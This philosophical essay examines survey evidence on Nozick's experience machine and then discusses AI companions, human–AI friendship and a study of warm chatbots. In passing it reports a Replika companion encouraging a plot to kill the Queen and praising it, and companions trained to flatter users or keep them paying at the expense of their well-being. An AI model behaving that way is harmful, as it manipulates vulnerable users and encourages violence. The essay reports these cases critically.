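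Weijers and Nicholls's objection to Lin depends on their view that choosing a life, preferring it and intuitively valuing it more highly are equivalent in most cases. If people can distinguish the better life from the safer choice, they can have the intuition behind Lin's first premise without hedging. But Lin then can't use Rowland's 90% to show how many people share that intuition, because some of those respondents may have been making the safer choice.

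The explanations that Rowland's respondents wrote don't suggest hedging. In most of them, respondents wrote that reality matters in itself. Someone who was hedging would more naturally have written that it *might* matter, or that Boris had nothing to lose. Weijers can't easily dismiss these explanations by replying that people often don't know the real causes of their judgments, because he relied on written explanations himself when he argued that students had misread Nozick.

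Rowland's account of the explanations is also incomplete. Rowland doesn't say how many respondents "most" refers to, and reports mistakes among the eight who chose the machine but gives no similar count for the 73 who chose reality. Some of the 73 may, for example, have worried that the machine would break down, despite being told it wouldn't.

People might also favor the freebie without being aware of it. In the abstract of their talk, *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018), Weijers and Nicholls say that freebies interfere with how readers make judgments. Buscicchi suggests that fast, intuitive thinking favors more good things over fewer when there is nothing to give up. If so, respondents would feel drawn to reality first and think of a reason afterwards.

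That is possible, but Buscicchi's position on it is unclear. He first says that the freebie problem explains people's reactions better than a belief in the value of reality does. A few pages later, he says he isn't trying to explain why 90% of Rowland's respondents chose reality, only to show that it was the most rational choice. The second claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish the first, because a choice can be rational for a cautious hedonist even if the people who made it weren't hedonists.

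### Making reality cost something

Weijers and Nicholls end their talk by proposing a better test, in which people can favor reality only by giving up a good deal of pleasure. The test describes two people. One lived his whole life in a machine that worked perfectly, never found out he was in it, and had very positive experiences overall. The other lived in reality and had slightly positive experiences overall. Both lives were very different from the respondent's own, a difference meant to reduce status quo bias. Respondents rate each life from 1 to 10 for how good it was for the person living it, so they can give both lives the same score.

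A small doubt about hedonism would not be enough to make someone favor reality in this test. Suppose the machine life scores 8 for pleasure and the real one 6, with the same reality scores as before. The real life would score higher overall only for someone who gave the rival theory more than 40% credence.

Ratings could also make Lin's comparison more informative. Someone with 95% credence in hedonism, answering in whole numbers, would give both of Lin's equally pleasant lives a 7. Someone who was sure of the rival theory would give the real life an 8 and the other a 4. A forced choice hides this difference, since both people would choose the real life.

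Weijers and Nicholls say it is reasonable to believe hedonism is false unless the vast majority of acceptable responses favor the machine life. Stranger NSQ is close to this test, since choosing reality there also means giving up a good deal of pleasure. In that scenario, 42 of 77 respondents favored the machine, which is not a vast majority. Eleven respondents gave uninformative reasons, according to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, but even if all 11 had chosen reality, leaving them out would raise support for the machine only to 64%. To reach 80%, Weijers would have to discard 25 of the 35 answers in favor of reality and none of those in favor of the machine.

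By the 2018 standard, then, Weijers's own survey makes it reasonable to believe that hedonism is false, though in the original paper he concluded that the same result gave no strong evidence either way. He moved from a standard that favors hedonism to one that counts against it. Neither reality nor the machine won a vast majority in Stranger NSQ. The argument he reconstructed with Schouten requires one for reality, while the 2018 test requires one for the machine.

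Weijers could reply that Stranger NSQ differs somewhat from the new test, because it involves a choice about the rest of Boris's life rather than a rating of two completed lives. He also admits that Stranger NSQ may have introduced biases of its own. He could also say that the new standard is too strict a way to judge hedonism, since people can be wrong about what is good for them.

The neutral conclusion has a different weakness, since the two answers are not equally informative. Buscicchi says that people who choose the bigger house may still value health insurance, just not as much as the extra space. Rowland makes a similar point about the machine. The 42 students who chose the machine may have valued reality too, so their answers give hedonism little support. The 35 who chose reality thought Boris should give up a lot of pleasure for it. Unless most of them misread the story or were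 biased in some other way, their answers are some evidence against hedonism, which is about as much as Lin claims.

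## Simulated relationships and AI companions

### Losing the people in a life

Someone who refuses the experience machine may care less about reality in general than about the real people in their life. In 2011, Basil Smith made a related objection to De Brigard's survey. Leaving either life can mean losing the people in it, so a student who stays in the machine may be attached to their friends rather than to the status quo. Weijers describes two reversed scenarios that Smith wrote, both with equally good experiences inside and outside the machine. In one, people who leave have to form new relationships. In the other, copies of everyone they know are waiting outside. Weijers objects that the version with copies has the freebie problem, because people lose nothing by leaving.

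Smith's objection fits De Brigard's results fairly well. The students who turned down a millionaire's life in Monaco would have lost everyone they knew by accepting it. Support for the machine was also somewhat higher when De Brigard described life outside as unfamiliar, which suggests that the people there would be different. But the difference was small, and it may reflect how strange life outside sounded rather than the loss of familiar people.

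In 2018 Weijers presented two online surveys that tested the objection more directly. His respondents were Americans on Mechanical Turk with at least a high school education. The first survey described a scenario in which it is 2062 and you have been offered a permanent place in an experience machine. You have tried one before, and your experiences in it were vastly more enjoyable than real life. Each machine serves one person, so you would meet no real people inside, only "enhanced versions of all your favorite people" and some new ones. When asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others, 42% of the 140 respondents said they should accept.

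The second survey adds that all your family, friends and dependents have already accepted places in their own machines. You will have no contact with them whether or not you accept, but the machine will give you the enhanced versions. Of 101 respondents, 68% said they should accept. The 26-point gap between the surveys is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), though with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 38 points.

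Weijers takes the fall in refusals from 58% to 32% to mean that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But the share of people who refuse doesn't measure how much each of them values reality. Suppose that 26 in every 100 people think real life is only slightly better than the machine. A small drop in the value of real life would change all their minds, and refusals would fall by the same 26 points.

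The added paragraph also changes more than the respondent's relationships. If everyone they trust has chosen the machine, respondents may take that as a recommendation and see the machine as a safer and wiser choice. They also no longer have to leave anyone behind, which they may find hard to ignore even when told to. Real life without family and friends would also be lonelier, so some people may have switched because it had become less pleasant, a reason a hedonist would accept. Other scenarios could separate some of these explanations. In one, the family could die in an accident, which removes the recommendation. In another, a town full of strangers could plug in while the family stays.

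The 32% who still refused chose a real life without their family and friends over a convincing simulation of them, so they can't have been trying to keep their existing relationships. Some may have feared the machine or been attached to the status quo, but others probably thought reality mattered even without the people they knew.

Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's choices. In the first survey, people were more likely to accept the machine if they were interested in virtual reality, had often felt depressed in the past week, or scored high on a measure of closed-mindedness. He tested many variables without correcting for their number, which he called "fishing". They included five personality traits, four measures of well-being and five aspects of the need for closure, a total of 14 without counting health, politics, religion and gaming. The best result, for virtual reality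 (p = 0.005), would not be significant after a standard strict correction for 14 tests. Neither virtual reality nor depression was a significant predictor in the second survey. All these figures come from slides for a workshop talk, so they are best treated as preliminary.

One of the weaker results fits poorly with the idea that people refuse the machine to protect their relationships. In the first survey, once Weijers controlled for other aspects of flourishing, people who described their relationships as supportive and rewarding were more likely to accept (p = 0.036), even though they had the most to lose. This result is as tentative as the others, but it appeared again in the second survey.

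### Real people, simulated people and chatbots

Weijers's surveys are about simulated people whom the user takes for real. Their results don't carry over easily to other relationships that involve technology.

| Relationship | Who is on the other side | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| Friends who meet online or in a game | A real person | That the friend is real, correctly |
| Loved ones in a one-person experience machine | Nobody | That they are real, mistakenly |
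| AI companion | A chatbot | Usually that it is a chatbot, correctly |

The surveys provide almost no evidence about friends who meet online, because a one-person machine has no other real people in it. Weijers and Munn, in *Technology and Consumer Psychological Wellbeing*, treat voice and video calls as a useful way to keep up important relationships. They add that some autistic people and people with visible disabilities may prefer text because they can engage more comfortably without visual cues. Nozick need not object to any of this. A survey could test whether a virtual setting in itself puts people off by offering respondents a machine that they enter with their friends.

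In *Simulating Pleasure*, a Daily Philosophy essay, Weijers, his Waikato colleague Nick Munn and Buscicchi discuss simulated people whom the user takes for real. They ask whether friends wouldn't be better if they always showed up on time, and offer two cases to readers who insist on real friends. In the first, you have lived in a machine all your life and can leave to meet your real parents, who sold you to the machine's makers as a baby. This is a poor test, because the parents sound awful and life outside is much more painful. In the second, your family and friends have all died in an accident, and you can keep seeing them only in a machine. This is better than the 2018 survey in one respect, because the family and friends haven't recommended the machine. The essay gives no figures for how people respond to the second case.

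*Simulating Pleasure* is playful and written in the voice of a hedonist, so it shouldn't be read as Weijers's settled view. His 2012 survey led him to a more neutral conclusion. In *Captive friends*, Weijers (2025) counted becoming a worse person as one way for a life to be less good. A hedonist could agree only if it led to less pleasure or more pain.

AI companions are further from Nozick's machine than either case in the essay. They take up only part of a user's life, and the user can stop. Someone can therefore have one without giving up their family, which removes a major reason for refusing the machine. Users also generally know they are talking to software, so they are not deceived in the way Nozick's child is, although they may be wrong about whether the chatbot cares about them. Nozick's machine delivers bliss by stipulation, but a companion is not guaranteed to please its user,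 so even a hedonist would need evidence before recommending one.

For these reasons, the surveys suggest at most that people object less to simulated company when real company is no longer available. The 68% figure doesn't measure how many people would want an AI companion or benefit from one.

### Friendship without feelings

In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) say two parties are friends only if a clear majority of their interactions are rewarding and each has positive intentions toward the other. Having positive intentions means wanting good things for the other party and thinking those things worth pursuing. A con artist is therefore not his victim's friend, even if he feels bad about the con. Two people who wish each other well but don't enjoy each other's company aren't friends either.

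This definition requires much less than Aristotle's account of the best friendships, in which people of excellent character help each other become better. Munn and Weijers reply that two children who enjoy playing together are real friends, and that few adults would have any friends by Aristotle's standard.

More controversially, the definition doesn't require any feelings. Most philosophers of friendship think friends must feel something, such as joy at each other's successes. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, argue that such feelings are only a sign of what matters, which is caring intentions and behavior. They imagine Charlie's two friends, Shelly and Sam. Shelly, who is very emotional, feels more joy at Charlie's success than Sam does, but Sam may want him to succeed even more. The example shows that stronger feelings don't make someone a better friend, but Sam still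 feels something. A more relevant case is depersonalization disorder, which Munn and Weijers say can leave people unable to feel such sentiments while they still understand their friendships and act to maintain them. But these people are still conscious, so the case doesn't show that something with no experiences could be a friend.

Munn and Weijers think human–AI friendship is probably possible already. Some people have paid for years to talk to Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, and Munn and Weijers take this as good evidence that the conversations are mostly rewarding. Developers can also give an AI the goal of promoting its user's well-being. This can count as a good intention because Munn and Weijers define intentions by their role in producing behavior, so an AI could have them without feeling anything. They say we could be surer of a programmed AI's good intentions than of another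 person's.

That confidence seems misplaced. Today's companions run on language models, so developers have to shape their behavior through training and can't simply write it in. The companies also want to make a profit, as Weijers and Munn themselves warn in *AI companions can relieve loneliness* (2024). They also describe how a Replika encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail's plot to kill the Queen, calling it "very wise". If a company trains a companion to keep people paying at the expense of their well-being, the companion looks more like the con artist than the friend. The definition still stands, but a product doesn't meet it just because its users find it friendly.

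Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that you can't sensibly be a friend to a chatbot. They also accept the common objection that a chatbot can't care about you.

1. Being a friend to something means caring about its good for its own sake.
2. It makes sense to do this only if the thing has a good of its own.
3. AI companions have no good of their own.
4. So nobody who understands what an AI companion is can be a friend to it.

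Lott and Hasselberger explain the third premise by comparing a car with a camel, and they think a chatbot is like the car. Oil changes are good for a car only because they help it do what people built it for, while food is good for a camel whether or not anyone wants to ride it.

Lott and Hasselberger argue that the character a user talks to is also a tool, because it is designed to serve human purposes. This is their answer to users who might say they love the character, not the software behind it. Their example is Lamentbot, an imaginary chatbot that plays a miserable person so that therapists can practice responding to grief. A virus that made the character happy would break the program. When Replika's makers removed erotic role-play in 2023, users had reason to be upset about what they had lost, but on this view they would be confused to worry about the chatbot for its own sake.

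Weijers's *Captive friends* contains a possible reply to Lott and Hasselberger, though it doesn't mention them. He says that things can be good or bad for an AI companion even if it feels no pleasure, as they can for a river, and that a software upgrade may help it. But Lott and Hasselberger accept that things can be good for a car in this sense. They would want to know whether the upgrade is good for the companion apart from what people want from it.

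A better reply is that a thing built for a purpose can still have a good of its own. People breed dogs to be gentle companions, yet Lott and Hasselberger agree that dogs can be friends because they are living things with their own needs. A machine that could suffer would seem to have something at stake too, whatever it was built for. Lott and Hasselberger limit their argument to existing systems, so the reply matters only if some existing AI companions can suffer. Comparing them to cars and staplers doesn't show whether they can.

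The disagreement is about more than the word "friend". Munn and Weijers require positive intentions on both sides, so the user must want things to go well for the companion. If Lott and Hasselberger are right, a clear-headed user can't want this for the companion's own sake, and the relationship is one-sided even on a definition that leaves out feelings.

Lott and Hasselberger also call a technological fix for loneliness a "conceptual confusion", because they think genuine friendship is the only true solution. This goes too far, since they accept that companions may comfort some people, and whether a companion makes a lonely person feel less lonely is a question for research. They argue more persuasively that people flourish by loving others as well as by being loved, and that a companion that needs nothing gives its user little chance to give love. A hedonist would count this as a loss only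 if it made the user's life less pleasant.

### Wanting a companion and liking it

Munn and Weijers remain fairly optimistic about human–AI friendship. In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (2025), they argue that these friendships can be valuable in some current and many future contexts, partly because they give people the experience of emotional support. In *AI companions* (2026), Weijers and Munn write that a billion people may soon consider an AI their friend, and examine the likely effects on well-being.

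Their 2024 article is more specific about benefits and risks. It cites a Stanford study of a thousand lonely students who used Replika, 30 of whom said, without being asked about suicide, that it had deterred them from suicide. As for the risks, constant praise may give users an inflated view of themselves, and easy sexual content may put them off more demanding relationships with people. A company can also change a companion or shut it down without notice. And if a companion objects to abuse but always comes back, its user may learn not to take "no" as a refusal.

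Weijers returns to this last problem in *Captive friends*. He thinks people locked in a room together forever could still be friends, so a friend need not be free to leave. But a companion that can't leave may be a *bad* friend, because it can encourage abuse. He proposes that companions should be able to end a relationship after warning the user and trying to fix the problem. The user could then start again with a new companion, so the company would keep its customer.

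Users can leave too, but Vlad, in *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*, thinks this freedom makes such products more tempting. She redesigns the experience machine so that a session lasts an hour or two, users remember their real lives, and they can come back whenever they like. People might try it as a joke, then find real life dull by comparison, neglect their friends, and return to the machine because they are lonely. Vlad expects many more people to use this machine than Nozick's, and thinks Replika fits the model well.

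Vlad has no data, but her argument exposes a limit of every survey in this debate. Respondents make one considered decision, whereas people may drift into using a companion through many small decisions. Drifting into it wouldn't show that simulated company is good for them. Vlad wants Nozick to be right about what matters, but worries that people will act against that anyway.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) have since tested part of this story in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They made these versions by adjusting the internal activity of a language model. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

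The researchers tested whether "liking" (how pleasant people find something) diverges from "wanting" (the desire to continue). At first, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of that change came from people getting used to the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by roughly 3 points, and the rest from people coming to like the cold ones more. But participants with warm chatbots felt sadder than the others when conversations ended, and this difference grew. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

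Across all the versions, 45% of participants came to like and want their chatbot more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person shows the latter pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Their measure of wanting is imperfect because it relies on sadness at the end of conversations, which rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

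These results still weaken Munn and Weijers's inference from payment to reward. Someone who wants a companion more while liking it less might keep paying for conversations they no longer find very rewarding. Vlad's story also needs some revision. She expects people to return because the machine is so enjoyable, but some of these participants became more attached as their enjoyment declined.

After four weeks, the warm chatbots had made no discernible difference to emotional health or social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. The estimates are precise enough to rule out anything but small average effects. However, Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, not with no chatbot, and studied members of the general population who used them in short daily sessions. A companion could help a very lonely person or harm a heavy user, and these averages would not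 show it.

The experiment also suggests that users may not remain sure that a companion is artificial. A month with a warm chatbot raised participants' belief in AI consciousness by about 5 points out of 100, although most still believed that AI isn't conscious. A single conversation had no clear effect. Some companion users may therefore move a little closer to the situation of people in Nozick's machine, who believe their simulated company is real.

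Evidence from existing users of AI companions looks less favorable but is harder to interpret. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively and lacked strong human support. It also found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, so some of the association may arise because already isolated people turned to AI.
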